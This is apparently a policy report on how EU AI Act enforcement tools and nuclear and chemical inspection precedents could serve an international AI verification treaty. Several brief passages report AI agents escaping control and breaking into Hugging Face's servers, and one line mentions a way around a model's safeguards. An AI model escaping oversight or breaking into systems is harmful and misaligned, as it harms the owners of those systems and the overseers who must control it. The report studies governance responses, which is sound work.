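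The often-cited maximum fine under the AI Act, 7% of turnover or €35 million, applies to the practices that Article 5 prohibits, such as social scoring, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. It also applies to breaches of the ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* explains that member states set the penalties for most breaches involving AI systems, within limits in the Act. A company that makes both a model and a chatbot could face the 7% maximum for the chatbot and the 3% maximum for the model.

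### How long a case takes

The implementing regulation sets no deadline for finishing a case. The best comparison is with the EU's other digital laws, particularly the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest technology companies treat their competitors and business customers.

| Company | Law | Opened | Decided | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Digital Markets Act | March 2024 | April 2025 | €500 million |
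| Meta | Digital Markets Act | March 2024 | April 2025 | €200 million |
| X | Digital Services Act | December 2023 | December 2025 | €120 million |
| Google | Digital Markets Act | Probably March 2024 | July 2026 | €890 million |

The Google figure is the total that etailment reported. The opening date is uncertain because it is based on the assumption that the decision ended the investigations the Commission had opened into Google's search results and app store.

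These cases took between 13 and 28 months. At that pace, a case opened against an AI developer in December 2026 would end between January 2028 and April 2029. By then the company might well have replaced the model several times. A fine could still punish the company, but limiting the harm from that model would require restricting it early.

The fines were also far below the legal maximum. Apple and Meta each paid about 0.15% of their annual turnover, under a law that allows 10%. The same share of a €20 billion turnover would be €30 million, compared with the AI Act's maximum of €600 million. Four cases are too few to predict a fine, and they don't show whether even the maximum would outweigh the gain from breaking the rules.

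The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. Requests for information or access, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of a proceeding all restart the five years, up to a total of ten years. The period is paused while a decision is before the Court of Justice. Once a fine becomes final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

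The limitation period starts when the breach occurs, not when it is discovered, so a company can escape a fine by hiding a breach until the period ends. If a company hid a one-off incident in 2026 and an employee revealed it in 2032, the Commission would probably be too late to fine it, unless the Commission had already asked about the incident or could treat the company's silence as a continuing breach. A treaty should start the period when the verifier learns of the breach.

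Any Commission decision under the Act can be challenged in court, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. The case normally starts in the General Court, and either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so challenging one carries some risk. They can annul other decisions, such as an order to withdraw a model, but can't replace them with their own.

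Court review can take much longer than the original case. In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in a competition case. The General Court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2024, 15 years after the Commission's decision. A company normally has to pay the fine or provide a bank guarantee while it appeals.

### Companies with nothing in Europe

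Article 54, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative there before placing a model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has prepared its technical documentation and met its other duties. It keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, answers reasoned requests from the AI Office and can receive official letters on the provider's behalf. Providers of open-source models below the upper tier are exempt from this requirement too.

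If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and immediately tell the AI Office why. This could be a useful warning, but the provider chooses and pays the representative, who may see only what the provider wants to show.

The representative probably can't be made to pay the provider's fine. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, argues that representatives themselves risk fines under Article 99. But the provision he cites concerns representatives of makers of high-risk AI systems, and Article 101, which covers models, mentions only providers.

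To collect a fine, the Commission therefore needs to reach the provider's assets. EU treaties make its fining decisions enforceable in every member state, where national authorities can seize bank accounts and other property. They may also be able to seize money that European customers owe the provider. Outside the EU, the decisions are mostly unenforceable. American courts, for example, traditionally refuse to enforce foreign governments' fines.

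Clearview AI is an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs online. Data protection authorities in France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it another €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that EU law didn't apply to it. The Dutch authority said that the earlier fines hadn't changed the company's behaviour, and began investigating whether it could hold the directors personally liable.

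An AI company in a similar position could ignore a fine for as long as it stayed away from Europe. The August requests included Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), so the AI Office may soon face this problem. The Office could still ask the provider to withdraw the model, and national authorities could act against European businesses that sold products built on it, but neither step would get the fine paid.

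### What a treaty body could use against companies

A treaty body could adopt the graded measures almost unchanged. It could start with a dialogue, accept a binding commitment, and ask a developer to withdraw a model only if these failed. Each member state would have to make these requests binding on its own developers. The right to reopen a case closed on false information is worth copying exactly, because a verifier will often have to close a case before it has all the facts.

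The right to be heard is also easy to copy, because a minimum period for replies, a page limit and access to the evidence don't depend on the EU market. A verifier should welcome this right because companies can correct the verifier's mistakes. Access to the full file would be the hardest part to agree on, because lawyers from one country might read another company's secrets. The verifier could let them read confidential documents only on its own premises, as the EU regulation already allows.

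Interim measures would be the most useful power in an emergency and the easiest to abuse, because a government could try to delay a rival country's leading model on thin evidence. A treaty could reduce that danger by making every order expire after, say, 30 days unless an independent judge extended it. It could also limit the first order to stopping a new release or keeping a model in its test environment, which would do less commercial damage than withdrawing a product people already use.

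Fines require a court or other decision-maker whose rulings national authorities will enforce. One precedent is the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the deep seabed beyond national waters and can impose monetary penalties on the companies it contracts with. Disputes can go to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, and member states must enforce the chamber's decisions as if their own highest court had made them.

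The Authority has this power over companies because they need a contract with it to mine. AI developers need no international permission to train a model, so a treaty would have to create a similar licence or rely on national courts to enforce its fines. Even a licence can fail if a powerful state stays outside the treaty. The United States never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, and in 2025 an American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm, applied to the US government for permission to mine the international seabed.

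## How far compliance depends on the EU market

Clearview could ignore its European fines because it had no European business to lose. The leading American AI developers sell in Europe, and so far they have mostly answered the AI Office's letters. The designers of a multilateral body need to know how much of this cooperation depends on European sales, because the body might have no power to shut developers out of a market.

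### Why foreign companies follow EU rules

Many companies outside Europe follow EU rules even for customers who live elsewhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012 and later wrote a book about it. For example, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, led some companies to change their privacy practices for all their users. Bradford argues that a jurisdiction has this influence only if five conditions hold.

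| Condition | Meaning | General-purpose AI models in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Selling there is worth more to a company than the cost of meeting the rules | A large market, though not the largest for American developers |
| Regulatory capacity | The regulator has the skill and the powers to enforce its rules | Strong powers, few staff |
| Strict rules | The rules demand more than other countries' rules do | Yes, compared with US federal law |
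| Inelastic targets | The people or things that the rules cover cannot easily move away | Customers stay in Europe, but training can happen anywhere |
| Non-divisibility | One standard for the whole world costs less than several | Depends on the rule |

The last condition matters most for verification. Training a frontier model costs so much that developers would not train a second one just for Europe. If EU copyright rules lead a developer to leave certain websites out of its training data, users in Brazil also get a model trained without those websites. A risk assessment also covers the same model wherever people use it. But a developer can send an incident report only to Brussels, give one government's testers access and refuse another's, and choose its launch date country by country. Most of what a verifier needs can be divided by country in this way.

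A developer can exclude the EU from a release with very little effort. When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in 2024, it needed only a licence clause to deny people living in the EU and companies based there any rights to the versions that could process images.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, applied Bradford's ideas to the AI Act while it was still a proposal. They distinguished a *de facto* effect, in which companies change the products they sell outside the EU, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws. They thought both were likely for parts of the EU's rules, and expected the EU to have more influence than the US or China. They considered the *de facto* effect especially likely at large US technology companies with high-risk AI systems.

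Nobody can check that last prediction until the high-risk rules apply. The proposal they studied also had no chapter on general-purpose models. The events of 2026 suggest that Washington has more influence over those models than they expected, at least over who gets access to them.

### What European customers are worth

Leading developers rarely publish their EU sales. The best figures come from Anthropic, which has been preparing to go public. According to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), the United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of the company's 2025 sales of almost $4.6 billion. That leaves a little over a third, or somewhat more than $1.5 billion, for the rest of the world, including the EU, Britain, Japan and India. If the EU made up half of that, which is only a guess, it would account for about 17% of Anthropic's sales.

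The sums are now much larger. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. If the split between countries had stayed the same, customers outside the United States would have paid more than $5.6 billion in that quarter. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, so it has no public prospectus to compare.

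A developer that left the EU market would lose its European revenue minus the cost of serving its customers there. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in that third quarter, but it could still lose a lot of money by leaving, because it would have trained its models whether or not it sold them in Europe.

### Comply, evade or leave

A provider's choice depends on five quantities:

- V is its yearly profit from the EU, in the sense just described and before any cost of compliance
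- C is the yearly cost of complying
- q is the chance that the Commission detects a breach
- F is the fine
- L is the profit lost if the Commission restricts the model on the EU market

A provider that complies gets V − C, one that leaves gets nothing, and one that stays and breaks the rules can expect V − q(F + L). Complying is therefore better than leaving if C is below V, and better than breaking the rules if C is below q(F + L).

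The following numbers are invented, in billions of euros: V = 2.0, C = 0.2, q = 0.25, F = 1.2 and L = 1.0. The fine is the maximum for a company with a turnover of €40 billion. The expected cost of evading is:

q(F + L) = 0.25 × (1.2 + 1.0) = 0.55

That is more than the 0.2 that compliance costs, so the provider complies. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Case | C | Expected cost of evading | Profit if it complies | Profit if it evades | Best choice |
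|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.2 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 1.45 | Comply |
| Complying delays the launch | 0.6 | 0.55 | 1.4 | 1.45 | Evade |
| The Commission penalises only one in three breaches it finds | 0.2 | 0.183 | 1.8 | 1.817 | Evade |
| Fine of 0.06, with a restriction | 0.2 | 0.265 | 1.8 | 1.735 | Comply |
| Fine of 0.06, no restriction | 0.2 | 0.015 | 1.8 | 1.985 | Evade |

A provider loses sales while it waits to launch. At €2 billion a year, a delay of ten or eleven weeks costs about €0.4 billion, which raises C from 0.2 to 0.6. The Act helps keep C low by letting providers launch without waiting for the Commission's approval. A treaty that required an inspector's approval before release would raise C, so it would also need better detection or heavier penalties.

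The fine of 0.06 in the last two rows is 0.15% of turnover, about the share that Apple and Meta paid under the Digital Markets Act. With a fine that small, the provider complies only because it fears losing the market. The Commission has never restricted a general-purpose model, and doing so would also take the model away from European businesses that use it. A developer might reasonably doubt that the Commission would block a tool that thousands of European programmers use every day.

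The calculation leaves out several reasons to comply that have little to do with the EU, such as a company's reputation, its employees' views and its lawyers' dislike of breaking any law. If Prović is right that the Code mostly records what developers already did, they would also have spent much of C anyway. So when a company that sells in Europe cooperates, that is weak evidence that it does so because of its European sales.

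### A model that nobody sells in Europe

If a developer never sells a model in the EU, V and L are zero for that model. If the Act also doesn't apply to the model, F is zero too, and the developer has no financial reason to comply.

Under the Commission's broader reading of the Act, the developer still risks a fine. If it sells other models in Europe, it has assets there, and the Commission calculates the maximum fine from the developer's worldwide turnover. With the invented numbers, the expected fine is 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3, which is more than the compliance cost of 0.2. But the developer would also consider the chance that a court rejects the Commission's reading. If that chance is 50%, the expected fine falls to 0.15, which is less than the compliance cost.

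The chance of detection would probably also be lower, because no customer has used the model. If q were 0.05, the expected fine would be only 0.06, even if the developer were certain to lose in court. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out that the Act's research exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. That limit might help the Commission after an agent has broken into somebody's servers, but it wouldn't raise the chance of finding a well-contained model that a developer keeps to itself.

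A developer can also use a model for months before selling it, for example to write code or run experiments. During that time, the prospect of European sales gives the developer a reason to comply only if it intends to release the model in Europe.

### Mythos, from April to September 2026

The clearest test of EU leverage so far concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic described the model as so good at finding security flaws that it would give access only to selected organisations. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, these organisations could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that Anthropic gave access to an inner circle of 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations.

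The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos when most European authorities knew little about it. Within days of the model's announcement, the institute published an assessment that described a significant leap over earlier models, but it could not determine whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. Of the eight European national cybersecurity agencies whose officials spoke to Politico, only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not tested the model. The UK institute had no large market behind it and no legal power to demand the model, but it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models.

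Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, attributed the EU's position to the fact that Anthropic had not released Mythos. She argued that the company would have had binding obligations if it had put the model on the market. That fits the calculation above, although the Commission counts some in-house use as placing a model on the market.

According to Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic by 11 May without getting access to the model. Washington opposed wider access on security grounds. Anthropic had also declined an invitation to a European Parliament hearing, citing short notice. Clubic reported that thirty members of the Parliament from six political groups wrote to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen to ask for access for ENISA.

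At the end of May, Anthropic offered to let ENISA join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the company had told the Commission over the weekend. An ENISA source told Agence Europe that nothing had been confirmed. The two sides then spent months negotiating what kind of access ENISA would get.

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with safeguards for the general public. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, reports that three days later the US government ordered the company to take both models offline, citing a reported way around the safeguards. It describes a worldwide shutdown, while White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* describes a Commerce Department requirement to block foreign nationals.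 Both could be true if Anthropic couldn't quickly check its users' nationality, but neither account establishes this.

*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept the preview version after the order, while ENISA lost its route to the model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the export control. The company had little influence over the decision because it was already in a dispute with the Department of War over military uses of its models.

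The Commerce Department had lifted its restrictions by 14 July, when Anthropic engineer Donny Greenberg told the Parliament's internal market committee that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries were taking part in Project Glasswing. It was still unclear whether foreign public institutions could use Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

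On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA did not have access to Mythos 5.1, the newest version. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the British institute didn't get 5.1 either. Skill and a good record had been enough for access in April, but apparently no longer were.

OpenAI moved much faster than Anthropic. It launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with warnings about the model's hacking abilities, and ENISA had access about a week later, according to Clubic. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) confirms that ENISA got access to Astra before Mythos 5.

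### Whether the EU's powers made a difference

The Commission's formal power to demand a model began on 2 August, after Anthropic's offer and less than six weeks before ENISA got access. This timing is consistent with the law having been decisive. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that in May the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, promised to obtain access "if needed" once those powers started. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the Parliament that Anthropic would then come under her office's jurisdiction if it wanted to operate in the EU.

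There is no public evidence that the Commission used them. It announced no decision under Article 92, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic". Article 55 sets out providers' duties and gives the Commission no right of access, although Clubic calls the case one of the article's first uses. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* noted that the Commission had not said whether its pressure produced the agreement.

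Anthropic had also made its offer two months before the powers existed. The reported obstacles after that were the terms of access and American restrictions, and an Article 92 decision could not have lifted an American export order. The prospect of a formal demand may have helped the two sides finish their negotiations, but it probably did little more. If it had been a strong threat, one might expect the EU to have obtained the newest version as well.

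ENISA also tested Mythos as a defender, to learn what attackers might soon be able to do. A test by the AI Office could lead to a fine, so a company may resist it even if it would welcome a test like ENISA's.

The law cannot explain OpenAI's openness either, since the company offered its earlier cyber model to the Commission in May. Commercial interest is a better explanation. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's work with governments, made the offer while a rival was in the news for keeping Europe out. European governments and companies are valuable customers, and a developer can win their trust by being more helpful than its competitors. This is also market leverage, but it works without a threat, and it is weaker when only one company has the ability that everyone wants to examine, as in April.

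The export order also meant that the EU could no longer use market access for those two models as leverage over Anthropic. Once the United States forbade foreign access to them, Anthropic's European profit from them fell to zero, whatever the EU did.

### Who signed the Code, and who refused

Signatures to the Code of Practice are another measure of developers' willingness to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission's first published list of signatories included no Chinese developers.

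Signing lowers C for a company that wants to comply, because the Code gives it a ready method, and may lower F as well. Meta gave up those advantages by not signing, but the Act still binds it. Its revenue was about $165 billion in 2024, so it could in theory be fined almost $5 billion. Most of that revenue comes from advertising, which has little to do with selling AI models. Meta can therefore easily keep a model out of Europe, but leaving Europe altogether would cost it a great deal.

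A verifier can't infer much about access to a company's models from its signature on the Code of Practice. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed, yet ENISA waited months for access to one company's model and about a week for the other's.

### Pressure from Washington

American trade threats mainly affect whether the Commission will penalise a breach it has found. In the third row of the table, the provider evades because it expects a penalty in only one case in three. With the starting numbers, evasion becomes the better choice once that share falls below about 36%.

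In February 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines and rules burdened American companies. In August he threatened to impose tariffs on countries with such rules and limit exports of American chips to them. After the EU fined X that December, the US trade representative listed European companies, including Mistral, that might face fees or restrictions in return. The United States also barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's digital laws, from entering the country.

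The EU has kept enforcing its other digital laws despite the threats, and it fined Google in July 2026, well after they began. The Commission agreed to lighten parts of the AI Act, but it cited Europe's competitiveness, so it is hard to know how much Washington contributed. The first AI fine against an American developer would be a better test of the threats' effect, because the EU can replace a search engine's design rules more easily than access to a frontier model.

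The US position may soften a little. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that EU officials see a better chance of a global AI agreement since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. But an executive department issued the June export order, and the new Congress would not directly control the next one. Developers also face some pressure within the United States. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that several American states were already investigating the incidents with escaped agents, ECO reported.

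### How Chinese developers respond

Chinese developers' responses to EU rules have depended on what they sell in Europe. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what it did with users' personal data. The company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority then blocked the app. DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, and CEPS notes that people could still download them, including through Hugging Face, after the ban and after investigations in 13 jurisdictions.

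DeepSeek earns little or nothing when a European downloads its weights, so a restriction would take almost no revenue from it. It did respond when a request was easy to meet. Italy's competition authority closed a separate case in January 2026 after DeepSeek agreed to warn users more clearly that its chatbot makes things up. Rules are easier to enforce against a company like Alibaba, which sells cloud computing from data centres in Germany and has assets that a court could seize.

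Chinese companies may also have answered the August requests for information. If Virkkunen meant all the recipients when she said that the companies had replied, Chinese developers cooperated more than the DeepSeek case suggests. However, the answers are confidential, and according to ECO she was talking about the requests to the largest companies.

CEPS proposes putting legal duties on the platforms that distribute open models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Both depend on European users, so the EU could make them remove a model or check its paperwork before hosting it. That would keep casual users and many businesses from getting the model, but a determined person could still find it because, as CEPS points out, copies spread through file-sharing networks that nobody manages.

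### Chips, cloud services and finance

Several states acting together could threaten to close a larger market than the EU can alone. This would still add only limited leverage over a company like Anthropic, which made only a little over a third of its 2025 sales outside the United States. Control over market access also gives states no leverage over a model that its developer does not release. To influence such a model, states need to control something the developer uses during training.

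Chips are the strongest candidate for a source of leverage other than the EU market. Taiwanese factories, chiefly TSMC's, make most of the world's most advanced chips, and according to Anthropic's prospectus, factories elsewhere will not reduce dependence on Taiwan much in the foreseeable future. TSMC relies on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can make. A group of states that included Taiwan and the Netherlands could allow sales of advanced chips only to data centres that accept inspection.

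The numbers show why this would work even for a model that nobody sells. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that losing its chip supply would cost a developer €10 billion. With a detection chance of only 5%, the expected loss is:

0.05 × €10 billion = €0.5 billion

That is more than the €0.2 billion that compliance costs in the example. But the threat would be credible only if the suppliers' governments acted together, and American companies design most of these chips. A group without the United States would have trouble using the threat against American developers, and Taiwan would hesitate to try because it relies on American support for its security. Chips already in data centres would also keep working for years, and China is building its own.

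Developers use cloud services both to train models and to sell them. Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales, or about $2.16 billion, and kept roughly 16% in fees. Both have large businesses in Europe. The EU or a group of states could order both companies to stop reselling a model if its developer refused to cooperate, which might be simpler than pursuing the developer.

That order would not affect a model still in training, but a duty to keep and share records of large computing jobs would. Anthropic rents much of its computing power, so its suppliers could provide the independent figures needed to check declared training runs. But Google and xAI can train on their own machines, and American law could stop a cloud company from handing over records held in the United States.

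When AI companies sell shares to the public, states gain more information about them than control over them. Anthropic's planned share sale included offers to the public in parts of Europe, Britain, Japan and several other countries, according to Hindustan Times, and could raise as much as $100 billion. EU law normally requires an approved prospectus before a company offers shares to the public, so European regulators could insist on a fuller account of safety incidents. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so companies have a reason to be accurate that doesn't depend on the AI Office.

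Refusing approval would be a fairly weak threat, because Anthropic could exclude the EU from its share sale and still list on Nasdaq. Google and Meta went public long ago and can fund their models with advertising revenue. A laboratory fully funded by its government doesn't need foreign investors or customers.

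## Verifying a state instead of a company

The AI Office supervises companies, but the parties to an international agreement would be governments. Each would be responsible for its developers and for any models it built itself. Many of the EU's tools depend on a government's power over companies, and no organisation has that power over governments.

### What changes when the party is a government

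Unlike a company under the AI Act, a state can refuse to be bound, and most treaties also let their members leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most states promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, lets a member withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The courts are weaker too. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. If the losing state ignores the judgment, the winner can turn to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

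The EU is an exception, because its Court of Justice can fine member states. In June 2024 it ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for breaking EU asylum law. Hungary didn't pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Hungary. An AI verification body would have no such payments to withhold from the United States or China.

A government can also hide things better than a company can. It can put a data centre inside a military base, close the airspace above it and classify the electricity records. It can order its companies to keep quiet. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and keep its secrets, and American agencies can attach gag orders to some demands for data. A developer that answered a foreign verifier truthfully might break its own country's law.

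Fines have little effect on a government that cheats for security reasons. Even a fine of €5 billion would be well under 1% of what the United States spends on defence in a year. If a government believes that a secret model could disable an enemy's air defences, it is unlikely to give the model up to avoid the fine.

A state's refusal to cooperate is also harder to interpret than a company's, because states often refuse for reasons unrelated to cheating. The Oxford University report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) cites Saddam Hussein's obstruction of UN weapons inspectors in Iraq. He feared that foreign powers would use what the inspectors learned about his security services to attack his regime. American and British leaders took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but after the 2003 invasion their search teams found no stockpiles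 of the kind the leaders had described.

### Military uses, which the AI Act leaves out

Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state, so the Commission could hardly have claimed authority over it. The Act still covers systems that have both military and civilian uses.

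The exemption mentions systems, not models, so it affects the rules on general-purpose models less directly. A developer that sells a model to everyone keeps its duties even if an army is among the customers. A developer that builds a model only for a foreign government's security agencies escapes the rules anyway, because it never places the model on the EU market. In June 2025, Anthropic announced a set of such models, Claude Gov, for American national-security customers.

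An agreement between rival states could not work with the AI Act's military exemption. The other parties would fear military projects most, and a government could exempt any project by moving it to its defence ministry. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the hard case, in which a treaty has to cover even the sensitive AI work of militaries and intelligence agencies. They think states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even then.

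The difference suggests a compromise, in which a treaty would cover large training runs wherever they happen, including on military bases, but not what an army does with a finished model. Armies would still worry about revealing where their computers are. Harack and colleagues suggest putting the chips in a shipping container, which both sides inspect and seal. The owner then moves the container to a secret location, while monitoring equipment inside keeps reporting whether anyone has tampered with it or broken the rules. They call the idea highly speculative.

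Nuclear safeguards also have a military gap. A state without nuclear weapons may withdraw material from inspection for a military use other than explosives, mainly to fuel submarines, if it first makes an arrangement with the IAEA. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers choose which of their civilian plants inspectors may visit.

### Three ways a state can be responsible

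The verifier's evidence and its best response both depend on the government's part in the breach.

A state may develop a forbidden model itself. It then has no customers, investors or foreign partners who might notice, and it can choose staff it trusts. The EU's document-based tools are almost useless here, because the state that is cheating also writes the documents. The verifier has to find the project from outside, through its chips, power supply or people.

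A state may instead shield a company that breaks the rules. The company probably bought its chips abroad and has employees who used to work elsewhere, and it may sell other models to foreigners. The verifier can compare the government's reports with what the chip suppliers, former employers, and foreign customers know. The government can still refuse to let inspectors in, so the verifier may have strong documentary evidence and be unable to pursue it.

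The third possibility is that a government supervises badly, perhaps because its regulator has too few staff or the company has deceived it. If a treaty had existed, the summer's incidents with escaped agents would fit best here, since nobody has seriously suggested that Washington wanted OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. The EU's methods carry over best to this case because the government, like the verifier, wants to know what happened. The verifier can share its test results, train inspectors and set a deadline for improvement.

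A state that shields a company and one that supervises it badly can look the same at first, because in both cases a developer has broken the rules and its government has reported nothing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, suggests requiring governments to report breaches. A government can usually discover a breach on its own territory sooner than a foreign verifier can, so its silence is a sign of complicity, though a fairly weak one, because an incompetent regulator is silent too.

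The government's response to the verifier's evidence is more revealing. Suppose the verifier learns of an undeclared training run in a rented data centre. A government that had missed the run can order the data centre that day to preserve its logs and let inspectors copy them. If the government instead takes three months to reply and then reports that someone has overwritten the logs, the cause may still be incompetence, but an agreement should let the verifier demand closer monitoring without proving bad faith.

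### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material, and the IAEA checks the declaration with the kind of measurements described earlier for plutonium. For about two decades, inspectors mainly checked whether declared material was still at the declared plants.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme. The programme had gone "virtually undetected" despite annual inspections of Iraq's declared facilities, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2017). *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history of the later reforms, reports that Iraq did some of the secret work in buildings next to those under inspection.

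Specialists disagree about how much the rules were to blame. The same history attributes the failure mainly to the safeguards system itself, and *Is the Additional Protocol Sufficient to Verify Iran's Nuclear Program?* (Chin and Lincy, 2015) describes a loophole that Iraq exploited. Others argue that the IAEA already had the legal authority to look for undeclared material but habitually didn't use it. Either way, an AI agreement should explicitly require the verifier to look for undeclared activity and give it the staff and budget to do so.

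The IAEA uncovered the programme under conditions that no ordinary treaty offers, because the Security Council had imposed the inspections on a defeated country in its ceasefire resolution. In an interview for a training history published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, a former inspector called these "dream conditions for verification".

In 1997 the IAEA's members approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can accept on top of its safeguards agreement. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening measures*, a state that accepts it gives the agency information about and access to nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make sensitive equipment. Inspectors may also collect environmental samples outside declared locations. They are appointed through a simpler procedure and get multiple-entry visas, so a state can't easily use paperwork to delay a visit.

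The protocol usually requires 24 hours' notice for a visit to check for undeclared activity, or two hours if inspectors are already at the site. It doesn't give them unlimited access. Once a state has both agreements fully in place, the IAEA can draw a conclusion about whether the state has undeclared material, as well as about its declared stock.

Parts of the protocol would translate well to AI. Chip factories and the makers of specialised memory correspond to the makers of sensitive nuclear equipment. Research without nuclear material has a rough counterpart in small experiments on new training methods, although a rule covering them would apply to every university computer science department. Environmental sampling has no counterpart. A swab from a wall can pick up uranium particles years after the work stopped, but a chip that trained a forbidden model carries no trace once someone has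 wiped the machine.

The main weakness of the Additional Protocol is that states can refuse it. By October 2017, 148 states had signed it and 129 had brought it into force, according to the Congressional Research Service. Iran signed in 2003, applied the protocol for about two years, stopped, applied it again under the 2015 nuclear deal, and stopped again in 2021. Chin and Lincy report that during the 2015 talks Iran's negotiators resisted inspection rights that went further, such as access to military sites. An AI agreement would do better to put the wider access in its main text, so that a state could not join without accepting it.

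### The chemical inspection that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention provided this wider access from the start. Its routine inspections check what states have declared. According to the American Chemical Society, by June 2014 the OPCW had carried out over 5,500 inspections in more than 80 countries and had visited over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. The Society describes these visits as cooperative events.

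The Chemical Weapons Convention provides challenge inspections for anything undeclared. Any member can demand one at any place in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 governments, can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of them vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms inspectors see, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. A member can instead ask the Council to help clarify a doubt about another member's compliance. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the member that raised it can request a special session of all the members under Article IX.

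No state had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, more than 20 years after the Convention took effect, and none appears to have done so since. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the Convention's first years without requesting one.

In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. OPCW investigators were already on their way to Douma, but their task was to establish whether someone had used chemical weapons there, not to search the suspected factories and laboratories.

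States are understandably reluctant to request inspections. A state that does so makes a public accusation, may reveal how its spies learned of the site, and will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. The accused state can also request an inspection in return.

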